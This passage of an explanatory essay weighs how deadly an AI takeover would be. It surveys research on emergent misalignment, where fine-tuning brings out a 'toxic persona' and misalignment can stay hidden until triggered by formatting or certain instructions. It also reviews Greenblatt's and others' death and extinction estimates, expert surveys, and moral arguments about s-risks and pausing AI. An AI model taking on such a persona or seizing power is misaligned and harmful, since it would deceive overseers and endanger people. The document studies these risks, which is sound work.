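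Emergent misalignment also occurs in smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Bad advice seems to cause emergent misalignment more easily than bad code does.

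### Why it happens and whether developers can repair it

One explanation is that the model has learned to play many characters from human writing, and the training brings out a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. They found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They also produced emergent misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, and that model sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

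Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did, so either the question-and-answer form or the AI's phrasing seems to matter. Other researchers put more weight on the intentions that the training data implies, or on the training process. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that nobody can yet decide between these explanations, because each rests on different models and data.

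The misalignment caused by training on insecure code looked easy to fix at first. Wang and colleagues removed it by training the model on about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

Later results are less encouraging. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to repair a model with only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

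A fix for misalignment can also hide it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in standard tests, but 25% were when it was instructed to format them like code. They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model to behave badly during training so that it is less likely to learn bad behavior as a general trait. GPT-4.1 models trained this way behaved much better with no special instructions, but some harmless instructions, such as to be truth-seeking, brought the misalignment back.

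These experiments make a malicious AI more plausible than it would be if training could produce only strange, inhuman goals. A model that has learned to play a villain may want things that involve people, and an unfamiliar situation such as a takeover might trigger that behaviour. However, wanting to rule or kill people is different from wanting them to suffer. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, dangerous advice and hostility to humans, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. They did not test whether a model would give up something it wanted in order to create suffering. It is also unclear whether the goals of a character that appears in some answers would persist as the settled goals of a superintelligence.

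### How likely these outcomes are

The general argument against s-risks being likely is that suffering would not serve most possible goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that most agents have reasons to shape the future in other ways, and that there is no direct evidence of s-risks. It considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. The two views may be compatible, because Sotala and Gloor count futures that are mostly good but contain a vast number of suffering minds as s-risks. Neither source gives a numerical probability.

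Greenblatt doesn't give an estimate for s-risks either. His 8% estimate for AIs that actively want to kill or alter people includes harm done as a threat, but it mostly concerns death. He adds that an AI whose training gave it odd preferences about people might create a somewhat bad universe, though probably one much less bad than a universe designed to maximize suffering.

Christiano doesn't think outcomes much worse than extinction are closely related to misaligned AI. There is a good case for this, because people who kept control of their AIs could use suffering digital workers, fill games with conscious characters for players to hurt, or punish criminals for thousands of years. Sotala and Gloor discuss several such futures and point out that a superintelligence with the right values could prevent them. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly concludes that making AIs do what their developers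 intend is neither enough to prevent s-risks nor clearly necessary.

The commenter arguing with Christiano accepted that s-risks might be almost as likely with aligned AI, but still wanted people to mention them when discussing takeover. Otherwise, someone who heard that a misaligned AI might spare humanity out of slight kindness could imagine that every world with survivors would be a small utopia.

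## How likely each outcome is thought to be

Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate of what would follow a takeover, in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He guesses that the chance of extinction would be about 25%, and that about half of the people now alive would die, on average across all the ways a takeover could go. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He began writing them to explain why his figures were much higher than someone else's.

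### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the ruling AIs would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them. He thinks impatience, competition or neglect would override a small reason about 20% of the time. That leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people would be protected well enough from the AIs' industry, which he rounds to 70%.

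He then lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 15%, because he thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would have a reason to spare people strong enough to justify using more than a thousandth of their resources. He also accounts for the possibility that some AIs might not want fast industrial growth. After both adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

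To this 15% he adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, and 5% from killing during the takeover itself. The total is 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

To see what happens when the inputs change, we can treat industry, the takeover and active hostility as separate dangers that people have to survive in turn. Let m be the chance that the AIs have a small reason to spare people, and f the chance that this reason fails. The chance that industry kills a large fraction of people is then

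u = 0.9 × (1 − m(1 − f)),

where the 0.9 allows for AIs that don't want fast growth. With m at 0.85 and f at 0.15, u is 25%, as in Greenblatt's notes. His figures imply that industry kills everyone in 60% of those cases and about 70% of people in the rest, and that it kills about 9% of people in all other cases. He expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people. If active hostility kills another 6%, the share of people who survive everything is

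(0.91 − 0.79u) × 0.75 × 0.94,

and the chance that humanity avoids extinction is

(1 − 0.6u) × 0.95 × 0.96.

Greenblatt's inputs give an expected death toll of 50% of people and a 22% chance of extinction. His own extinction estimate is slightly higher because he adds the risks together and rounds up.

| Inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 22% | 50% |
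| A small reason to spare people is certain | 16% | 43% |
| It is 50% likely | 37% | 65% |
| It is 15% likely | 52% | 80% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 18% | 33% |
| The takeover kills half of humanity on average, with a 10% chance of extinction | 27% | 67% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AIs have a reason to spare people. The expected number of deaths depends about equally on that and on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt is very unsure about the violence, and writes that the takeover could kill most people or almost no one. Even if every ruling AI had a small reason to spare people, over 40% of people would die, because a small reason does little to restrain an AI that is still fighting for power.

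The 85% is also less well supported than it looks. Greenblatt has separately put the chance that an AI would itself be slightly kind in the right way at roughly 50%. To reach 85%, rewards from aliens, simulators or other branches would have to give the AI a reason to spare humans in 70% of the cases where it didn't care about them. For someone who gives those rewards no weight, the 50% row applies, and extinction there is well over one and a half times as likely as with Greenblatt's own inputs.

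### Other people's estimates

In 2023, Paul Christiano wrote that the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%. In a separate list that year, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, which also implies a 50% chance of mass death if a takeover happens. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Outcomes in which most people die account for 20 of those 46 percentage points, so his estimates imply that most people would more likely than not survive such damage.

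John Clark Levin's figure for expected deaths after a takeover is much higher, at about 89%. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These three figures can't all assume a takeover, because together they make expected deaths only about 33%. They do produce 89% if a takeover happens only in the 37% of futures where more than 1% of people die. Taking the middle group's deaths as half of humanity,

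(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89.

If that is how Levin got his figure, he left out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to about 70%.

A reader who replied to Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes shares many of his intuitions but puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader attributes about 1% to preferences the AI picked up in training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches, and 5% to 10% to aliens. The 15% row in the table above shows roughly what this would mean for deaths, assuming the rest of Greenblatt's figures.

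Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die, but they disagree with Greenblatt partly about what counts as dying. Discussing his own essay on why an AI would kill us, Soares said he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He expected any such future to begin with the destruction of everyone's bodies, which he counts as death even if aliens later restore people from stored scans. He also thinks people would be dead if an AI replaced them with a version of humanity it liked better. Greenblatt agrees that replacement is death, but under his definition restored people could count as survivors.

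| Who | Estimate | What it assumes | What counts as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; about 50% of people die | Misaligned AIs seize effectively all power | Also covers extreme alteration and uploading that a person would reject |
| Christiano | About 50% chance that billions die | An AI takeover | Not defined further |
| Levin | About 89% of people die | An AI takeover, apparently one that kills more than 1% of people | Ordinary death; his extinction figure also covers a tiny remnant in captivity |
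| Greenblatt's reader | 10% to 15% chance that AIs care even slightly | An AI takeover | No estimate of deaths |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certainty that everyone dies | Someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods | For Soares, also covers replacement and later restoration from scans |

Unlike the other estimates, Yudkowsky and Soares's includes the chance that a superintelligence takes over at all, not just what it does afterwards.

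### Surveys that join extinction with disempowerment

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the best-known survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey was answered by 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, in October 2023. Respondents received randomly assigned versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The paper's original edition (2024) gives the results for each version.

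| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Each version of the question treats extinction and disempowerment as one outcome, so the answers don't show what researchers think would happen to people after a takeover.

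The results also show how much wording matters. The median estimate for catastrophe from losing control of AI was twice the median for catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the broader category includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, and those asked the more specific question seem to have pictured a frightening scenario.

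Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the related criticism that worried specialists skewed the result by responding in disproportionate numbers. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried specialists did not produce the result, but it doesn't show that a differently worded question would have got the same answer.

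Surveys in 2026 used similar wording with more worried groups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard gave a median between 40% and 60% before the event, though they had chosen to attend. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In the comments, one of them put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

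### Surveys that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths alone in a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. These are the median forecasts for the effects of AI by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
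|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the extinction row by the catastrophe row suggests that roughly a fifth to a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. This is close to Greenblatt's 25% but doesn't independently support it, because the tournament also counted catastrophes in which people used AI to kill one another. The tournament also defined extinction differently. If the only survivors were 3,000 people whom an AI kept in an enclosure, that would count as extinction under the tournament's definition but not under Greenblatt's.

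Some forecasters doubted extinction because they thought the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely challenging, people would defend themselves, and an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in very remote places. This is a good argument against a weak AI killing everyone on purpose. It is weaker against the possibility that an AI's industry overheats the planet, because the heat would kill people in remote places without the AI having to find them.

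The same disagreement came up again in 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views for eight weeks. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of their main disagreements was whether killing all humans would stay difficult for an advanced AI. By the end, the worried group gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. They had considered including a permanent dystopia but could not define one satisfactorily, so a takeover that left people comfortable and powerless would not have counted.

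The two groups were much closer on the wider question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Both also expected AI to eventually replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Such a change need not involve a hostile takeover, but these forecasts suggest that the sceptics' very low figure for 2100 came partly from expecting slow change, and not only from confidence that people would stay in charge.

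Slow change now looks less likely, since AI has advanced much faster than superforecasters expected. In a questionnaire after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. The AI experts who answered raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that by 2100 it will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 10%. The question groups disasters that kill just over a tenth of humanity with those that kill everyone, and a takeover without mass deaths would not count. The newest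 of these surveys therefore doesn't show how its experts would divide the risk between extinction and disempowerment.

### Forecasts with nothing to check them against

All the figures above are judgements expressed as numbers, because no AI has ever taken over the world and there are no past cases to count, as an insurer can count house fires. Breaking a judgement into steps, as Greenblatt does, makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the inputs are no more reliable.

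Nobody could wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so the Forecasting Research Institute partly rewarded tournament participants for predicting what the others would say. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best were less worried than the rest, with a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. This might mean that good forecasters see less danger, or only that superforecasters know one another's opinions well. There is some evidence that people who do well by this method make better short-range forecasts, but very little about forecasts decades ahead.

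Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the form of the question. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but a median of 5% could still depend heavily on how the survey asked the question.

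More information about current AI might not reduce the disagreement either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments of optimists and pessimists on a popular interview podcast. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts. The organisers of the 2023 collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

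Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, mostly accepts Greenblatt's figures for what would follow a takeover, but the two are colleagues and have presumably influenced each other. One commenter on Christiano's 2023 list had similar numbers and thought this mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. Christiano said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Given that much variation, the difference between a 25% and a 35% chance of extinction means very little, but the difference between 25% and near-certainty reflects a real dispute about whether a ruling AI would have any reason to keep people alive.

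## How the difference between extinction and disempowerment changes the expected cost

If only a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, a takeover is less bad than if nearly all of them would. How much less bad depends on what one counts as a loss. The expected cost of a takeover is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome is, added up over all the outcomes:

C = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

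The probabilities (p) are predictions, but the costs (c) depend on one's moral views.

### The same takeover on three moral views

Suppose a bleak forecaster thinks every takeover would kill everyone. A milder forecaster thinks 25% would, and that the others would kill a third of people on average, so the average takeover would kill half of humanity. (These figures are close to Greenblatt's.) Both think that 1% of takeovers would kill everyone and also lead to an s-risk.

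Someone who cares only about people now alive can set the cost of everybody's death at 1. If a share D of people die, and living without power takes away a share d of what the survivors' lives would otherwise have been worth, the cost is

D + (1 − D)d.

If d is zero, cutting deaths from 100% to 50% halves the cost. If survivors lose anything by being powerless, the improvement is smaller. Paul Christiano once made a comparison that gives a rough value for d. He wrote that having no control over the future and a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as having no control and a 90% chance. By this formula,

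(0.5 + 0.5d) / (0.9 + 0.1d) = 0.7,

so d is about 0.3. The milder forecaster's expected cost is then 0.65.

Someone who cares about the whole long-run future also counts everything that people and their descendants could have done with the reachable universe. Suppose survivors get a billionth of it, about 20 galaxies, which is far more than they would get under most proposals for sparing people. If value is proportional to resources and nothing the AI does with its share has any value, the takeover still destroys all but a billionth of the future's value.

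A third person might count suffering 1,000 times as heavily as happiness. If an s-risk would contain as much suffering as a good future would contain happiness, this person would put the loss from an s-risk at 1,001, of which 1 is for the lost future and 1,000 is for the suffering.

| | People now alive | Whole long-run future | Suffering counts 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
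| A third die and the rest live without power | 0.53 | 0.999999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Everyone dies and there is an s-risk | 1 | 2 | 1,001 |
| **Expected cost, bleak forecast** | 1.00 | 1.01 | 11.00 |
| **Expected cost, milder forecast** | 0.65 | 1.01 | 11.00 |

Each column has its own unit, so the numbers are comparable down a column but not across a row.

The two forecasters disagree about the fate of four billion people, but their totals in the long-run column differ by less than one part in a billion. The 1% chance of an s-risk adds over ten million times as much to that column as the survivors' galaxies subtract from it. In the last column, ten elevenths of the cost comes from suffering. An increase of less than one in a trillion in the chance of an s-risk would offset the entire benefit of having survivors.

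The result for the long-run future depends heavily on the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources. If every tenfold increase in stars instead added the same amount of value, starting from a single star, survivors with 10¹² of the 10²¹ stars would keep 12/21, or about 57%, of the future's value. The milder forecaster's expected cost would then fall from 1.01 to about 0.58. Someone who mainly wants human civilisation to continue, and doesn't much mind how large it gets, therefore has a strong reason to care whether an AI spares people.

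### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for counting the whole future comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates how many potential lives are lost when people delay settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. With lifetimes of about a century, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

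Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas an existential catastrophe wastes almost all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same reduction would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

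Because existential risk covers more than extinction, Bostrom's argument also applies to a takeover that leaves people alive on one planet. An online guide, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that writers who use the phrase today usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion into space rather than from delay. Expansion by a misaligned AI would be flawed in this sense, even if it were fast.

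### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the more general claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after about the next hundred years.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares spending on malaria bed nets with spending to reduce the risk from AI. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, the paper assumes at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On those minimum figures, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. The paper's main estimate is that 10²⁴ people (or beings that matter as much) will live in the future on average, so $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. Even if humanity never leaves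 the Earth and only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives.

The effects of most of what we do now will have become unpredictable long before then. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that would last an extremely long time once the world entered them, such as extinction or rule by a superintelligence. They point out that a ruling AI might build an enormous workforce of digital minds, whose welfare could matter morally.

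A common objection comes from person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On these views, never being born harms nobody, so extinction is bad only for those who die. Greaves and MacAskill reply that if a vast population will exist after a takeover anyway, improving those lives is good even on most of these views. That reply works only if the universe the AI controls contains minds that can be well or badly off.

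They concede that their argument needs future welfare to count as much as present welfare. If welfare counts 1% less each year and the population stays constant, everything more than 1,000 years from now makes up about one part in 23,000 of the total weight. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption.

Other critics say we are clueless about the far future. A longtermist in the Middle Ages, for example, might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we must act on the information we have, and that money can also go to research or into a fund for later. They admit that their numbers are based on little hard evidence, but consider it unreasonable to choose numbers low enough to make bed nets the better use of money.

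Another objection, described in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, is that it seems fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. They regard this as one of the most pressing objections, but argue that refusing to pursue small chances of enormous benefits also has implausible consequences.

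Under some moral views, benefits to different people also cannot be added up. Such a view might imply that no number of tiny benefits to different people can outweigh saving one person from death. A donation today to improve the long-term future gives each future person only a minute chance of a better life, while a child without a bed net may die this year. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill fail to show that such views are clearly mistaken, and that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to try to accommodate them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is right.

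These objections make it unwise to rely on the long-run column alone. Someone unsure which view is correct still has reason to care a great deal whether four billion people live or die.

### What an AI-run future would be worth

The table gives no value to anything a ruling AI does for itself, an assumption that not everyone accepts. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. He thinks it is arrogant to suppose that our form of life should last forever. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

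Yudkowsky and Soares would also like humanity to one day build minds greater than its own, which need not resemble people. But they object to killing everyone now alive, and they doubt that the successors would be worth having. In *Losing the Future*, another supplement to their book, they describe a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star and no one feels any happiness about it. They reason that the most efficient superintelligence would probably not need feelings, just as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played superbly without feeling pleasure or pain. Happiness would then be common in the far future only if something powerful wanted it there.

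They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. An AI that did care about happy experiences might fill galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, which they would consider a tragedy compared with what the future could have been.

Even under that bleak forecast, an AI-run future could have some value. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI creates happy minds, and that the result would be worth a tenth as much as a future under human control. The expected value of the AI's universe is then 2% of the value of a human-controlled future, which is 20 million times the billionth that human survivors might keep. For someone who cares about the whole long-run future, the AI's goals matter far more than whether it spares people.

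In a 2018 essay, Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as one under human control. He thought some misaligned AIs would qualify, such as a civilisation that evolved in a simulation much as ours did on Earth, because he saw no strong reason to think our values are better than theirs.

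He was wary of assuming that ordinary AIs would qualify. He thought it just as accurate to compare AIs to companies as to our children, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising profit rather than descendants making strange art. He also warned against confusing whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether its goals are good. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still want things that would make the universe worthless.

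Christiano's best guess was that what misaligned AIs did for themselves would be valuable enough to make up for 25% of what we lose by building them, though he could imagine changing this estimate to zero or to more than 90%. At 25%, the cost of extinction in the table's long-run column falls from 1 to 0.75. He still strongly preferred AI that people could direct, because they could then think longer before making an irreversible choice.

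*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people undervalue AI-run futures because they picture a paperclip maker, when AIs trained on human data might want much more familiar things. The essay suggests that this makes it unclear whether work to align AI does any good from a utilitarian point of view, although it is much more clearly good for humanity and for people now alive. In a separate online discussion, one participant guessed that human control would preserve about two thirds of the value the future would have under his own considered values, and that AI control would preserve about a ninth. Another thought an AI-run future would be worse than nothing on average, partly because of the risk of suffering.

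Estimates of how much the average misaligned AI would care about people may be too high for the ones that take over, because AIs that care strongly about people are less likely to do so.

Human survival does not guarantee a good future. MacAskill's 2025 *Better Futures* work is about how good the future would be if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 30% of the value of the best possible future. Making survival certain would add 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of that value, while making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would add 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. With these invented numbers, improving the future would add 21 times as much value as preventing extinction. A takeover that spares people counts as survival in this calculation, but it could permanently prevent most of the 63% gain.

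### How often the difference should change a decision

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90% probably shouldn't change your actions much. With d at 0.3, the expected cost to people now alive is 0.48 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, about twice as much. By contrast, the worried and sceptical groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 differed by a factor of more than 160 on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

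Christiano made the same point about his comparison of a 50% and a 90% chance of death. Even if one were only half as alarming as the other, he thought the difference would matter very little compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. Another participant in that discussion compared it to a house at risk of flooding. The owner would take precautions whether the chance of a flood this week was 30% or 80%, and would not work twice as hard at 80%.

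The difference matters more when preventing a takeover would itself do serious harm. The commenter arguing with Christiano gave the example of halting AI development indefinitely. People whom advanced AI could have saved might then die of old age, and a 50% chance of dying in a takeover might seem preferable.

### Pausing AI while people age

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this trade-off for people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if medicine can keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

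(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%.

Bostrom adds that the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence might be 100%, because a misaligned AI would not necessarily kill everyone. This depends on what happens to the survivors. If a takeover were certain, half of humanity died and the rest lived for 1,400 years, people would get 700 years on average, compared with 40 without superintelligence. If the AI gave survivors no new medicine and they lived for another 40 years, the average would be 20. The highest tolerable chance of a takeover would then be about 98.6%.

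Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. We can adapt his formula to a takeover that leaves survivors. Let p be the chance of a takeover if developers launch today, C its cost to people now alive, and r the rate at which safety work lowers the chance. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[ pC(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

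or zero if this is negative. Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate in his model, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Suppose p is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year.

| What a takeover does to people now alive | C | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 1 | 9.4 years |
| Kills half, and survivors lose 30% of what their lives would be worth | 0.65 | 5.3 years |
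| Kills half, and survivors lose nothing | 0.5 | 2.8 years |

Here the best delay differs by several years depending on whether takeovers would cause extinction. With p at 20%, the best delay would be about eight months if takeovers killed everyone and zero in the other two cases.

Bostrom says his analysis, which leaves out future generations, doesn't support any particular policy on its own, so these delays aren't recommendations. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. His more detailed models therefore often favour moving quickly until that point, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban.

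The calculation has drawn strong criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter complained that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. The reply was that the calculation covers only one part of a fuller moral view, and that this part is worth studying separately.

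Another critic objected that the same arithmetic would approve a deal that killed 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. A calculation based on average life expectancy does treat the certain death of half of humanity the same as a 50% chance that everyone dies. Many people would consider the 50% chance much worse because it could end the human species, so the calculation leaves out one of the main reasons for caring about extinction in particular.

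For someone who counts the whole long-run future, whether people would survive a takeover makes almost no difference to how long a pause is worth accepting. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing that future by more than one in 100 million.

The people who decide when to launch may weigh the risk differently from either group. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Safety techniques might then just make them willing to launch earlier. A leader who believed that most people would survive a takeover could also be tempted to launch earlier.

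### Fewer takeovers or less deadly ones

A similar conflict arises over what to fund. A project that prevents a tenth of takeovers, without changing the rest, reduces the total expected cost by a tenth on all three moral views. Suppose another project lowers the average death toll of a takeover from 50% to 40%, perhaps by protecting people from engineered pandemics. The cost to people now alive falls from 0.65 to 0.58, or about 11%, so someone who cares only about them should slightly prefer the second project if the two are equally expensive. Someone focused on the long-run future should choose the first, unless better defences against pandemics would also prevent takeovers.

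Trying to make AIs care about people is harder to judge. It could save billions of lives after a takeover, but it might also make an AI more likely to create minds that suffer. If suffering counts 1,000 times over, raising the chance of an s-risk from 1% to 1.1% is as bad as losing the entire future. A weight that large can dominate a decision, and nobody can estimate the chance of an s-risk to a tenth of a percentage point. People who give suffering extra weight still have reason to look closely at how developers teach AIs to care about humans.

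### What to tell the public

Yudkowsky and Soares are honest when they say that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but someone who shares Greenblatt's estimates would mislead people by repeating that claim, even to support a policy they would all favour. Christiano thought that a 50% chance of misaligned AI killing everyone was practically as alarming as 95%, and a much more reasonable best guess. If he is right, exaggerating the risk gains very little. A third participant in his discussion thought the lower figure might even motivate people more, because they could do more to change the outcome.

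An accurate estimate of deaths can still mislead people if they assume that survivors would keep some control over the future. Someone with Greenblatt's views could drop the claim of certain extinction and still warn that a takeover would probably end human control of the future for good. They could add that it would kill about half of humanity on average, or about four billion people, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. They should also say that these numbers are guesses.
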